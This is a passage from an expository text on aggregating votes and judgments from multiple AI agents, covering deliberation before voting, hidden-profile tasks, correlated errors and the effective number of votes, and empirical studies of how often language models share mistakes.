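The company could fix this by letting a single vote for "fault" decide, provided it knows in advance that a positive test is conclusive. A simpler solution is to let the agents report their results before they vote. Since they all want the right answer, none of them has a reason to lie.

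### Voting thresholds after a discussion

The number of votes a decision needs may matter much less if agents can talk before they vote. In *Deliberative Voting*, Gerardi and Yariv (2006) studied groups of n members that choose between two options, where one option wins if it gets at least r votes. A voting rule can sustain an outcome if no member could gain by lying in the discussion or changing its vote. They found that, with discussion, every threshold r from 2 to n − 1 can sustain the same set of outcomes.

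To see why, suppose the members report what they know, work out which option to choose, and then all vote for it. Under any of these thresholds, one member voting differently doesn't change the result, so no member has a reason to do so. A member might still gain by lying during the discussion, but that depends on how its report affects the choice, not on the threshold. Under a unanimity rule, a single dissenter can block the decision, so the rule can't sustain any additional outcomes and may sustain fewer.

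In one of Gerardi and Yariv's examples, four jurors each receive a clue that is right 75% of the time. The fourth juror wants to convict only if guilt is more than 60% likely. One possible plan is to convict if at least two of the first three clues point to guilt. If a conviction takes two votes, the jurors can carry out this plan without discussion, because the first three can vote according to their clues while the fourth always votes to acquit.

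If a conviction takes three votes, the plan works only if the fourth juror always votes to convict. That vote changes the verdict only when exactly two of the other three clues point to guilt. If the fourth clue then points to innocence, guilt is only 50% likely, so the fourth juror would vote to acquit and the plan would fail. If the jurors have a discussion first, all four can vote the same way, and the plan works under either threshold.

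The theorem concerns which outcomes are possible, and some of these are implausible when interests conflict. Gerardi and Yariv imagine twelve jurors with no private information, of whom nine want to acquit and three want to convict. In principle, all twelve could vote to convict, since none could change the result alone. But if jurors never vote for the option they like less, the defendant is convicted when conviction requires one to three votes and acquitted when it requires four to twelve. The equivalence still holds under this restriction if what the others know could change any member's mind, and if each member's own information can sometimes affect which option it prefers.

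Differing interests also make honest discussion harder. *Deliberation, Preference Uncertainty, and Voting Rules* shows that a unanimity rule can support a full exchange of information only if it is common knowledge that all members always want the same thing. In *Deliberation and Voting*, Odora finds that when voters agree in some situations and disagree in others, truthful communication is not an equilibrium under any voting rule if the electorate is large enough.

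If the agents are copies of one model and all seek the correct answer, requiring a two-thirds majority instead of a simple one should make little difference once they have shared all their evidence. If they represent different departments, such as sales, support and legal, the threshold can still decide the outcome, and the agents may withhold information.

### Hidden profiles

The theory assumes that agents with a common aim will tell one another what they know. Psychologists have tested this on people since the 1980s with a task called a hidden profile. All group members know some facts that favour a wrong option. Other facts, each known to only one member, reveal the right option when combined.

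*Systematic Failures in Collective Reasoning under Distributed Information in Multi-Agent LLMs* (Li, Naito and Shirado, 2025) introduces HiddenBench, a set of 65 such tasks. In one of them, four agents must choose where to evacuate people. All four know that West City and East Town are well supplied and that a mudslide blocks the walking trails to North Hill. One agent also knows that the river is just below the bridge to West City, and another knows that a dam upstream is about to release water. A third knows that a supply truck was heading for the tunnel to East Town, and the fourth knows that a fire is blocking the truck. The right choice is North Hill, which people can still reach by road.

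As with the coins, each private fact means little alone, so the agent that knows about the river has no strong reason to mention the river until it hears about the dam.

Across 15 models, groups chose correctly 30.1% of the time after discussion, compared with 80.7% for a single agent given all the facts. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, choosing correctly 67.1% of the time in groups and 98.1% alone. Models that reasoned better alone did not always do better in groups. GPT-5 versions, for example, scored highly with all the facts but were not much better in groups than the smaller GPT-4.1-mini.

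People find these tasks hard too. On three of them, human groups scored 12.5% before discussion and 38.5% after it, while people given all the facts scored 60.4%. GPT-4.1 agents scored 0.8% before discussion and 23.3% after it, and 73.3% when they had all the facts. Warning the agents that they might hold different information raised their score after discussion to 36.7%, and telling them to share everything raised it to 46.7%.

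Li and colleagues changed the discussion on 18 of the tasks to find out whether the agents failed to share facts or failed to use them. The table shows the percentages of correct answers.

| Discussion | GPT-4.1 | Gemini 2.5 Flash |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 3.7 | 17.3 |
| With an extra agent that summarises each round | 24.1 | 71.3 |
| Exchange facts, then decide | 80.0 | 72.7 |
| All facts revealed in the first message | 92.6 | 98.2 |

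Agents that had seen every fact nearly always chose correctly, so the main problem was clearly in sharing the facts. In the "exchange facts, then decide" version, each agent spends two rounds sharing one or two relevant facts and giving a reason why the leading option might be wrong. It then summarises the evidence and votes. The gain over ordinary discussion may be exaggerated, because ordinary discussion did unusually badly in this comparison. Elsewhere in the study, GPT-4.1 averaged 32.1% on the 58 four-agent tasks.

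In *Consilience* (Babu, Kaur and colleagues, 2026), a controller runs the discussion. After each message, all agents report their probabilities, and the controller decides whether to ask for a challenge, a clarification or new evidence. It directs challenges to the agent that disagrees most with the group, and evidence requests to the agent that has spoken least. Across 12 models, this method was more accurate than fixed or unstructured discussion, and sometimes more accurate than groups in which every agent had all the facts.

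The system also comes with a statistical guarantee that each step scores close to the best one available. The score is based on uncertainty, disagreement, repetition and similar signs of progress, so the guarantee doesn't cover the correctness of the final answer. Checking a step against the alternatives requires trying them all, which takes more computation.

### When private facts mislead

In hidden-profile tasks, the option that leads at the start is always wrong, so any method that makes agents doubt the leading option gets an advantage it wouldn't have elsewhere. The exchange protocol's instruction to criticise the leading option is one such method, so some of its success may come from the design of the tasks.

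*Rare, Relevant, and Still Wrong* (Imel, Charradi and colleagues, 2026) measured how strong this bias is by giving a model a written record of facts from a HiddenBench task and asking it to decide. With only the private facts, Qwen2.5-7B was right 91.3% of the time, about 21 points more than with all the facts. With only the shared facts, it was right 5.6% of the time, so a rule of keeping the rarest facts looks very effective on such tasks.

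The researchers then wrote 60 new problems, each with five facts that support the right option, three true but misleading facts, and four irrelevant ones. Each of the three groups of facts could be shared or private, which gave 480 tasks. The table shows how often the model chose correctly from a record that had room for only some of the facts, except in the last two rows.

| Facts in the record | Qwen2.5-7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
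|---|---|---|
| Rarest first | 64.0 | 63.0 |
| Random choice | 64.5 | 63.4 |
| Most relevant first | 72.6 | 74.6 |
| All facts | 73.1 | 72.6 |
| None | 42.2 | 30.6 |

When private facts were as likely to mislead as to help, preferring them was no better than choosing facts at random. Choosing relevant facts did better on average. But in the classic arrangement, where the misleading facts are shared, it scored 20 to 32 points lower than the rarest-first rule, because the misleading facts are also relevant.

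The models also gave more weight to facts labelled as coming from several agents. The researchers had given those facts to every agent, so the repetition was not extra evidence. Removing the labels raised accuracy in the classic arrangement by 13 to 24 points. L made a similar mistake in the first example, where it would have counted J's test log twice.

All of these comparisons used scripted discussions in which the agents stated every fact. When Imel and colleagues let agents talk freely on HiddenBench tasks, no method of selecting facts beat another, and a model that read the full transcript did worse than one with no notes. Improving the summary can't recover facts that no agent mentioned. This is a reason to have each agent list what it knows before any agent proposes an answer, at least when the lists are short enough for the others to read.

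## What shared errors do to a majority

Listing facts before a vote doesn't help if every agent has the same misleading fact or draws the same wrong conclusion from it. A majority vote can correct mistakes that agents make independently, but not a mistake that most of them share.

### Why agents err together without talking

The jury theorem assumes that votes are independent given the true answer, so that once the answer is known, one agent's vote carries no information about another's. Dietrich and List (2004), in *A model of jury decisions where all jurors have the same evidence*, show how easily this assumption fails. Suppose an observer knows that a defendant is guilty and sees the first ten jurors vote "not guilty". The observer will suspect that the evidence is misleading and expect the eleventh juror to get it wrong too.

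AI agents share many influences besides evidence. Agents in one system usually get the same prompt and the same documents. They may also have the same habits of reasoning, such as trusting any log that looks complete. Different models can share influences too. *Don't Always Pick the Highest-Performing Model* (Turkmen, Buyukates and Bastopcu, 2026) notes that models from one family tend to share training data, architectures and ways of failing.

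A common influence may have nothing to do with the question being decided. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012), in *Independent Opinions?*, give the example of sunny weather that makes every juror more lenient. A phrase in a prompt could similarly make every agent more likely to approve a program. Dietrich and Spiekermann conclude that independence is plausible only if one holds fixed both the truth and all the common causes of the opinions. Even then, the opinions are independent only if the agents do not directly influence one another's opinions.

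Dependence can also arise without a common cause, and it isn't always harmful. In another of their examples, two suspects will meet only if both leave home at noon, and a different agent watches each suspect. Each agent expects a meeting if its own suspect leaves. An agent is wrong only when its suspect leaves and the other suspect stays home, and then the other agent is right. The agents' errors never coincide, because each agent has different evidence.

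### How many independent votes a group is worth

The harm from correlated errors can be seen in the average of the votes. Each vote scores 1 if it is right and 0 if it is wrong. If every agent has competence p, each score has variance σ² = p(1 − p). If the scores of any two agents have correlation r, their covariance is rσ².

The variance of the total score is the sum of n variances and n(n − 1) covariances, or nσ² + n(n − 1)rσ². Dividing by n² gives the variance of the average:

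σ²(1 + (n − 1)r)/n.

The average of m independent votes has variance σ²/m. The two variances are equal when

m = n/(1 + (n − 1)r).

The effective number of votes is the number of independent votes whose average would be as reliable as the average of the actual votes. If the average correlation between the votes' errors, r, is positive, the effective number approaches 1/r as the group grows and never exceeds it.

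| Correlation r | 5 agents | 25 agents | 100 agents | Upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5 | 25 | 100 | none |
| 0.1 | 3.6 | 7.4 | 9.2 | 10 |
| 0.3 | 2.3 | 3.0 | 3.3 | 3.3 |
| 0.5 | 1.7 | 1.9 | 2.0 | 2 |

With a correlation of 0.3, going from 25 agents to 100 quadruples the cost of running them and adds the equivalent of about a fifth of an independent vote. But the formula only describes how much the share of correct votes varies. How often the majority is wrong also depends on how the shared errors are spread over the questions.

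### The error that more votes cannot remove

Li and Hai (2026), in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*, use a standard model of that spread, which banks also use to study loans that default together. On each question, agent i has a hidden score

Z_i = √ρ W + √(1 − ρ) ε_i.

W is a difficulty that all the agents face, and ε_i is agent i's own luck. W and all the ε_i are independent draws from a standard normal distribution, the bell curve with mean 0 and variance 1. The correlation between any two agents' hidden scores is ρ. An agent is right if its score is no higher than a cut-off, c.

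Each score is standard normal, so an agent is right with probability Φ(c), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. For agents with competence p, the cut-off is therefore c = Φ⁻¹(p), which is about 0.84 when p is 0.8.

For any given value of W, the agents' votes are independent. Each agent is more likely right than wrong if √ρ W is below c, because its own luck is as likely to lower its score as to raise it. In a very large group, the majority is then almost certainly right. If √ρ W is above c, the majority is almost certainly wrong. An unlimited majority therefore fails whenever W exceeds c/√ρ, which happens with probability

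Φ(−Φ⁻¹(p)/√ρ).

With p = 0.8 and ρ = 0.6, W has to exceed about 1.09, which happens about 14% of the time, so even an unlimited number of agents lowers the error rate only from 20% to 14%. Five agents already lower it to 16%, so adding a sixth would help little. A majority of five independent agents of the same competence would be wrong only 5.8% of the time.

Turkmen and colleagues prove that if the agents are equally accurate and equally correlated, and both answers are equally likely, the same error remains even under the best possible rule for combining their votes. To do better, the designer has to change the agents, give them new information, or use something other than their votes.

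The statistical model seems to describe language models reasonably well. Turkmen and colleagues fitted a version of it to 12 language models' answers to yes-or-no medical questions, with a separate hidden correlation for each pair. It closely reproduced how often any given number of the language models got the same question wrong. They tested it on the same data they had fitted it to, but they had matched only pairs of language models, so its accuracy on errors shared by larger groups is some evidence in its favour.

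### Hidden scores are not observed errors

The error formula uses a different correlation, ρ, from the r in the effective-number formula. A company can calculate r directly from a record of right and wrong answers, but it has to infer ρ using a statistical model. When the correlation is positive, ρ is larger than r because reducing a score to "right" or "wrong" discards information. The table converts between ρ and r for agents that are right 80% of the time.

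| Hidden correlation ρ | Observed correlation r | Upper limit on effective votes | Error of an unlimited majority |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.11 | 9.5 | 3.0% |
| 0.4 | 0.23 | 4.4 | 9.2% |
| 0.6 | 0.37 | 2.7 | 13.9% |
| 0.8 | 0.56 | 1.8 | 17.3% |

Confusing the observed correlation with the hidden one leads to substantial mistakes. A designer who put an observed correlation of 0.37 into the error formula would expect a large majority to be wrong 8.3% of the time, when the rate under the model is 13.9%. Putting the hidden correlation of 0.6 into the effective-number formula would give a limit of 1.7 votes instead of 2.7. The conversion between the two correlations also depends on the agents' competence. For agents that are right half the time, a hidden correlation of 0.6 corresponds to an observed one of 0.41 rather than 0.37.

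### When all the agents read the same evidence

The hidden-score model does not specify where the shared difficulty comes from. In Dietrich and List's model, it comes from the evidence, which is affected by the truth and is all the jurors see. Even an ideal observer, who interprets the evidence as well as possible, would be wrong if, say, the wind had blown an innocent person's hair to the scene of the crime. Each juror is more likely than not to reach the ideal observer's verdict, and the jurors' votes are independent given the evidence.

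As the jury grows, individual errors in interpreting the evidence cancel out, and the majority becomes almost certain to reach the verdict an ideal observer would reach from the same evidence. The probability that the majority is right therefore approaches the probability that the evidence isn't misleading, which adding jurors doesn't change.

Suppose the company's agents all read the same error log to decide whether a version is faulty. The log points to the right answer for 90% of faulty versions and 90% of safe ones, and each agent draws the conclusion the log supports 80% of the time. One agent is then right 74% of the time (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2, since an agent that misreads a misleading log is right by accident). A majority vote among five agents is right 85.4% of the time and one among eleven 89.1%, but adding more agents can't raise the accuracy above 90%.

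Dietrich and List contrast this with a jury in which every new member brings new, independent evidence. Such a jury can approach certainty. The company would therefore gain more by having each agent run its own test on the program than by asking more agents to read the same log. The tests have to differ, because agents that all use the same flawed sample of files are still sharing their evidence.

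Even the 90% limit may be too high for AI agents, because it assumes that they usually interpret the evidence well, whatever the evidence is. Agents with similar training may all misread a certain kind of log, and a large group of them will then settle on the misreading even when an ideal observer would have found the truth.

### When more voters make the wrong answer more certain

Extra votes lower accuracy on a yes-or-no question that each agent usually gets wrong, even if the votes are independent given the question. The agents share a bias toward the wrong answer, so the majority becomes more likely to choose it as more agents vote.

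Dietrich and Spiekermann's theorem covers a mixture of easy and hard questions. Each agent is right with probability p, above one half, on easy questions and with probability 1 − p on hard ones. As the group grows, the majority's accuracy approaches the share of questions that are easy, as it does with repeated samples from one model. Larger groups are therefore more accurate if most questions are easy and less accurate if most are hard.

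The theorem needs the two probabilities to be equally far from one half. Suppose agents are right 95% of the time on easy questions, which make up three fifths of the total, and 40% of the time on hard ones. One agent is then right 73.0% of the time overall. A majority of three does slightly better, at 73.6%, but a majority of five falls to 72.6% and a majority of 101 to 60.8%. Adding voters helps little on the easy questions because agents already get nearly all of them right, but on the hard ones it lowers the chance of a right answer from 40% with one agent to about 2% with 101.

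The weaker version of the jury theorem described earlier rules out such cases, because it requires competence to be above one half by any given amount at least as often as it is below one half by the same amount. The agents then tend to be competent, though not on every question. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2013), in *Epistemic Democracy with Defensible Premises*, sum up this version as "large crowds are fallible but better than small groups".

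In 2026, Dietrich and List extended this result to numerical answers, with the median as the group's estimate. Their Theorem 5 assumes that an agent's chance of not guessing too low and its chance of not guessing too high each tend to exceed one half. It also assumes that agents are equally competent, and independent given all their common influences. Under these assumptions, the median of a larger group is at least as likely to be exactly right as that of a smaller one. But that probability stays below certainty unless the agents are competent in every situation that can arise.

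In 1907 the statistician Francis Galton reported on about 800 people who had guessed the weight of an ox at a fair. The median guess was 1,207 pounds, and the true weight was 1,198. Everyone had looked at the same ox, which shows that shared evidence can be harmless when it is good. If the ox had been standing in a hollow, most people might have guessed too low, and another 800 guesses would not have corrected the error.

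A bias that agents share on particular questions calls for a different remedy from a shared influence that varies at random. Suppose that in one system, one prompt wording in five misleads every agent, whatever the question, while in another, one question in five misleads every agent, whatever the wording. If all the agents get the same wording for each question, both systems have the same record, with all the agents right 80% of the time and all wrong the other 20%.

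Giving each of five agents a separately chosen wording would raise the majority's accuracy from 80% to 94.2% if the wordings cause the shared errors, but would leave it unchanged if the questions do. The company can't tell which is the cause from a correlation measured in a single run, but it can find out by asking the same questions again with new wordings and checking whether the agents fail on the same ones.

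### When unanimity should reassure less

A unanimous vote is stronger evidence when the agents would be unlikely to agree if they were wrong. Suppose five agents all call a version faulty, and faulty and safe versions are equally common. If the agents are independent and each is right 74% of the time, the version is faulty with probability 99.5%. If they are equally accurate but all rely on the same error log, as in the earlier example, the probability is only 89.9%.

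More agents would barely change that figure, because the log is right only 90% of the time. Dietrich and List point out that if a court requires more certainty than the evidence can give, even a unanimous jury of ten million can't justify a conviction. In a very large group, the size of the majority also stops mattering. Four votes in five for "faulty" are as strong a sign as a unanimous vote, since both show only whether the log indicates a fault. If just one version in ten is faulty to begin with, a unanimous "faulty" vote from such a group leaves an even chance that the version is safe.

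Unanimity can even be weaker evidence than a divided vote. Suppose half of all versions are safe, and ten agents each approve a safe version 80% of the time, independently. One dangerous version in ten has a kind of fault that all the agents tend to overlook, and each agent approves those versions 95% of the time. Each agent approves the other dangerous versions 20% of the time.

If eight of the ten agents approve a version, there is a 98% probability that it is safe. If all ten approve it, the probability drops to 64%. All ten agents approve a safe version only 11% of the time, but they approve a version with the overlooked fault 60% of the time. A couple of objections are a sign that the agents are judging the version separately.

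In Li and Hai's model, if agents' errors are more strongly correlated on bad cases than on good ones, the best rule for a large group may accept a proposal with a solid majority and reject one with almost unanimous support. If the correlations are equal, more approvals are always better evidence. Their average estimates of the correlation between models from different families were close, at about 0.58 for good cases and 0.60 for bad ones. A designer therefore needs a specific reason to distrust unanimity more than a split vote, such as a known type of fault that all the agents miss.

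### When a majority still works

A majority can be nearly infallible even when its members share some influence. *Bridging Dependence* (Karge, 2026) studies a common model in which each agent copies an opinion leader with probability π and otherwise judges independently. The leader and the agents are equally competent. The correlation between two agents' votes is then π², the probability that both copy the leader.

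Suppose the agents have a competence of 0.8. When the leader is wrong, another agent is right only if it ignores the leader and judges correctly, which has probability 0.8 × (1 − π). This exceeds one half as long as π is below 0.375, which corresponds to a correlation between votes of less than about 0.14. The majority in a large group then overrules the leader's mistakes, and its accuracy approaches 100% as the group grows. If π is 0.5, the majority in a large group repeats the leader's mistakes and is right 80% of the time, the same as a single agent.

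With π at 0.3, the correlation is 0.09 and the group is never worth more than about 11 effective votes, yet its majority becomes almost certain to be right as the group grows. So the effective number of votes doesn't limit the majority's accuracy. In the hidden-score model, however, any positive correlation leaves some error however many agents vote, because the shared difficulty has no upper bound and some questions are always hard enough to mislead most of the agents. The leader's influence is bounded, and if it is weak enough, it never turns a majority the wrong way.

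A low average correlation is therefore reassuring only if the shared influence is overwhelming on few questions. That is doubtful for language models, because they can all have learned the same popular misconception from their training data.

Other theorems restrict the correlation directly. Karge describes a 1992 result by K. K. Ladha that allows votes to be correlated but limits their average correlation. Pivato (2017), in *Epistemic democracy with correlated voters*, proves that a suitably chosen voting rule approaches the correct answer if the average covariance between voters becomes small as the group grows. This can hold even when voters influence one another through a social network or average their opinions, as in the DeGroot model.

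Pivato's condition fits the variance formula, in which the variance of the average approaches zero only if r does. Whether r shrinks depends on which agents a designer adds. Suppose a group of 1,000 agents consists of 200 copies each of five models, where copies always give the same answer and different models err independently. The average correlation r is about 0.2, and the group is equivalent to five independent voters. Ten copies each of 100 such models would be equivalent to 100. Adding more copies of the original five models would never raise the group above five, so meeting the condition requires continually adding models that make different mistakes.

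## How often AI models make the same mistakes

Asking several different models is worthwhile only if they get different questions wrong. Researchers have measured how often models make the same mistakes on tasks including law, mathematics and numerical estimation. The models usually shared many more mistakes than they would if their errors were independent, though the tests themselves can cause part of the overlap.

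### Two panels that gained little from voting

In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, Kohli (2026) had nine models from seven developers judge 1,000 pairs of sentences. The models included Claude Sonnet 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-4o. For each pair, a model decided whether the first sentence implied the second, contradicted it or did neither. An answer counted as wrong if it differed from the majority view of 100 people who had judged the same pair.

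The average correlation between two judges' errors was 0.391, which makes the nine judges' votes equivalent to 2.18 independent votes. All nine judges were right on 290 pairs and wrong on 51, or 5.1%. If their errors were independent, they would be expected to all be wrong on fewer than one pair. The majority was right 72.0% of the time, compared with 71.8% for the best single judge and about 94% predicted for independent judges of the same ability.

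Kohli got similar results on two other sets of sentences and on a task that compared pairs of replies, with 1.99 to 2.48 effective votes. On all three, the best judge alone beat the panel. Asking the judges to reason step by step about the original sentences raised the correlation to 0.456, so the extra reasoning did not make them more independent.

Manrique, Gutiérrez and colleagues (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, gave 15 models 305 legal questions with four options each. A majority vote got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, got 90.5%. Some of that gap comes from giving weak models an equal vote (the least accurate scored 57.7%). But if models with these accuracies had erred independently, the majority would have been right about 98% of the time. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time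 on average.

At least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. Manrique and colleagues conclude that the models collectively have the knowledge to answer, but that no unsupervised way of combining their answers can recover it. However, if 15 models guessed at random among four options, at least one would be right 98.7% of the time (1 − 0.75¹⁵), so the 98.4% figure is weak evidence of knowledge.

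### Ways to measure shared mistakes

Studies measure overlap in models' errors in several ways. For example, suppose models R and S answer 100 four-option questions, and each gets 80 right. Both are wrong on 10 questions, and on 6 of those they choose the same wrong option. The last column of the table assumes that independent models spread their errors evenly over the wrong options.

| Measure | R and S | Independent models |
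|---|---|---|
| Questions both get wrong | 10% | 4% |
| Correlation between errors | 0.375 | 0 |
| Same wrong answer when both are wrong | 60% | 33% |
| Agreement adjusted for accuracy | 0.31 | 0 |

The correlation depends only on whether each model was right. It would still be 0.375 if R and S never chose the same wrong option, although their wrong answers would then split the vote. Of the 51 pairs of sentences that all nine judges in Kohli's panel got wrong, the judges all chose the same wrong label for 29 and split between the two wrong labels for the other 22.

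In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) used results from two public leaderboards to measure how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong. On one leaderboard, where 71 models answered 14,042 questions with four options, the rate was 60%, compared with 33% by chance. On the other, where 349 models answered 12,032 questions, most with ten options, the rate was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% by chance.

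This measure leaves out how often both models are wrong in the first place. The adjusted agreement in the table takes account of that too. It is a simple version of a measure that Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, call CAPA:

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

R and S give the same answer to 76 of the 100 questions, and 70 of those answers are correct. Independent models with 80% accuracy would agree 65.3% of the time (0.8² + 0.2²/3). The adjusted agreement is therefore (0.76 − 0.653)/(1 − 0.653), or 0.31. If R and S never chose the same wrong option, their adjusted agreement would be 0.13.

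Goel and colleagues calculate agreement from the probabilities each model gives to all the options. If one model gives two options 51% and 49%, and another gives them 49% and 51%, the models count as agreeing about half the time. Comparing only their preferred options would count them as disagreeing completely.

### Questions that defeat every model

Error rates and correlations for pairs of models do not determine how often a larger group fails. Chen (2026) proves this in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* with an example of three models that are each wrong half the time, with no correlation between the errors of any two. In one version, all three are right on a quarter of the questions and exactly two are wrong on the rest. In the other, all three are wrong on a quarter of the questions and exactly one is wrong on the rest. The error rates and pairwise correlations are the same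 in both versions, but a majority vote is right 25% of the time in the first and 75% in the second.

Chen therefore counted the questions that every model got wrong. On 330 competition mathematics problems from the MATH-500 set, 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all failed on 17 (5.2%). A vote, or a judge that has to pick one of the models' answers, could thus score at most 94.8% on these problems. The best single model scored 83.6%.

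The hidden-score model from the previous section, fitted to the correlations between pairs, predicts that all 67 AI models would fail together on only 2.1% of the problems. Allowing a different correlation for each pair raises this to 2.3%. Turkmen and colleagues had found that a model of this kind closely fitted the shared errors of 12 language models. The two findings are compatible because the gap Chen found between the observed and predicted rates grows with the size of the group. There is no gap for two models, and for all 67 the observed rate is about 2.5 times the predicted rate.

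Chen's first analysis exaggerated this gap by using the observed correlation (0.53) instead of the hidden one (0.78). This gave a predicted rate of 0.16%, and the observed rate was 32 times that.

How often models appear to fail together depends heavily on the format of the questions. Chen gave 18 models 79 graduate-level science questions without answer options. At least one model had answered each question correctly in multiple-choice form. All 18 models failed on 10 of the questions when five AI judges graded the answers by majority vote. The count would have been 3 if one judge's approval had been enough to mark an answer correct, and 19 if all five had needed to approve. Even the lowest count suggests that multiple-choice tests hide some shared failures, because at least one model in a large group will usually guess correctly.

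### Shared errors that come from the test

Models can seem to share a bias when some questions are harder than others. Suppose every model is right 95% of the time on the easy half of a test and 55% of the time on the hard half, and errors are independent on each question. Over the whole test, the errors of any two models have a correlation of 0.21, even though the models share no misconception. A majority vote among enough of these models would be right on nearly every question.

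Whether models seem to agree too often depends on the baseline used for comparison. *The Subjectivity of Monoculture* (2026) points out that models can agree more than their accuracies predict just because they all succeed on easy questions and fail on hard ones. A baseline that accounts for difficulty isn't neutral either, because researchers have to define difficulty relative to a particular set of models and questions.

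Kohli used disagreement among the 100 people as a measure of difficulty. When Kohli shuffled each judge's errors among questions of similar difficulty, the average correlation fell from 0.39 to 0.06, so difficulty for people explains only a small part of the overlap. Ambiguity doesn't explain the overlap either, since the nine judges were still worth only 2.67 votes on the 179 sentence pairs where at least 80% of people agreed. But a question that people find easy may be hard for all language models, so shared difficulty could still account for more of the correlation than the shuffling test suggests.

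Kohli also estimated that panels of ten people would be worth 4.0 to 5.8 effective votes. This comparison favours people, because Kohli simulated the panels by drawing from the same 100 labels that defined the right answer. A mistake that most of the people shared would therefore count as correct.

Some questions that every model gets wrong are unfair. In the Colombian law test, all 15 models failed the same five questions. One depended on a document that the models had not received, one was ambiguous, and one concerned a contested legal doctrine. On the other two, the right option was "both" or "none", and the models chose a more specific answer. A sixth question, which only one model got right, had a self-contradictory option, "thirty percent (10%)".

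Wrong answer keys can also make models seem to share mistakes, because models that all give the correct answer are all marked wrong. In a study of numerical estimates, *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) audited the answer key and flagged 5.5% of its answers as possibly wrong. Removing those questions changed the models' average error per question by only 5.3%, so wrong keys were not the main cause of the overlap in errors.

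Grading software can make mistakes too. An early version of Chen's grader misread long answers and misstated one model's accuracy by 26 percentage points, so Chen regraded all the results. For a programming test, Chen kept only problems for which the grader accepted a known correct solution. All 18 models tested still failed the same 5 of the 63 problems, and a faulty grader probably doesn't explain those failures.

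The order of the answer options can also create a pattern in models' errors. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, looked for groups of questions that models tended to get right or wrong together. Across 24 models, the strongest pattern beyond overall skill was a preference for certain answer letters. When Ali rotated the options, the pattern followed the letters rather than the questions. This pattern depended on one small model, Llama-3.2-1B, and only a smaller effect remained when that model was excluded. Ali also found that reusing a random seed or a set of example questions throughout a test can make a single model's errors look connected.

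Most of these checks need a set of correct answers, which a company facing a new question won't have. *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models* (Gorbett, Shaham and Jana, 2026) describes a check that works without one. If two models both accept "sixty-one is smaller than seventy-two" and both accept "sixty-one is larger than seventy-two", they must share an error. After Gorbett and colleagues corrected for the models' tendency to say yes, such contradictions exposed 30% to 78% of the shared errors, depending on the dataset. The check misses cases where both models accept the false statement and reject the true one.

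### Which models make the same mistakes

Errors overlap most between repeated answers from the same model. Fortuna and Bertalanič collected 2.5 million answers from 15 open-weight models, with 3 to 72 billion parameters, to 529 questions asking for rough estimates of quantities. They measured errors in powers of ten. The errors of two answers from the same model had a correlation of 0.906, compared with 0.591 for two answers from different models. In terms of squared error, thirty answers are therefore equivalent to 1.10 independent answers if they come from one model, and to 1.65 if each pair has the lower correlation.

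For any given question, a model's repeated answers were independent, as the jury theorem requires. But each model had its own typical error on each question, which averaging can't remove. Combining thirty answers from one model reduced the average error by a median of only 1.7%. If the answers had also been unbiased on each question, the reduction would have been 74% to 79%. All 15 models overestimated small quantities and underestimated large ones, but this pattern explained only about 17% of the typical errors.

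Chen found a similar difference on MMLU-Pro. Repeated answers from the best model had a correlation of 0.80, compared with 0.42 between six different models of similar accuracy. A vote among three answers from different models was on average 2.7 percentage points more accurate than a vote among three answers from the best model. When Chen combined three models without matching their accuracy, their vote scored on average 10 points below the best of the three on the same questions.

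Choosing models from different developers or families helps much less than using several models instead of one. The table shows average correlations between records of which answers were right or wrong. Gorbett and colleagues used two kinds of probes, small classifiers that read a model's verdict from its internal activations.

| Study | Same family | Different families |
|---|---|---|
| Chen, mixed benchmarks | 0.53 | 0.46 |
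| Chen, MMLU-Pro | 0.40 | 0.38 |
| Kohli, pairs of sentences | 0.44 | 0.39 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, mass-mean probes | 0.36 | 0.26 |
| Gorbett and colleagues, logistic probes | 0.42 | 0.35 |

Fortuna and Bertalanič found no clear family effect on numerical estimates. In Kohli's panel, each of the three most strongly correlated pairs combined models from different developers. The highest correlation was 0.60, between Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

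Even a real fall in correlation may prevent few shared mistakes. Gorbett and colleagues studied 15 open-weight models that judged whether claims were true. If two models accept false claims at rates p₁ and p₂, and their errors have correlation r, the share of false claims that both accept is

p₁p₂ + r√(p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)).

If two models each accept 20% of false claims and their errors have a correlation of 0.36, both accept the same false claim 9.8% of the time. Lowering the correlation to 0.26 reduces this shared error rate to 8.2%. Keeping the correlation at 0.36 but lowering each model's own error rate to 15% reduces the shared rate to 6.8%.

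The measured gains from mixing families were smaller still. With mass-mean probes, the share of false claims that both models accepted was 9.8% within families and 8.9% across them. With logistic probes, it was 8.4% within families and 8.9% across them. The cross-family pairs included some less accurate models, which cancelled the benefit of lower correlation. When Gorbett and colleagues left those models out, the share with logistic probes was 8.4% for both groups.

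Kim and colleagues estimated several influences together. On the larger leaderboard, sharing a developer raised the rate of identical wrong answers by 6.6 percentage points, and sharing a base architecture raised it by 7.6. Models of similar size also overlapped more. Two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed on wrong answers 5 points more often than two average models. On the smaller leaderboard, that difference was 13.5 points, while sharing a developer added only 2.2. It is therefore unclear from these results whether accuracy or common origin matters more.

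A public description of a model may not reveal what it shares with other models. Kim and colleagues found that Google's Text Unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3 gave the same wrong answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, and they knew of no publicly stated connection between the two. A designer would have to compare the models' answers to discover such a pair.

Manrique and colleagues also found that the four strongest models in their test formed a cluster, and they conclude that similarity between models is related more to capability than to developer. The cluster is poor evidence about shared errors because they grouped models by how often they chose the same option, including the correct one. Two models that are each right 90% of the time must agree on at least 80% of questions, even if they never make the same mistake.

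### Whether better models share more mistakes

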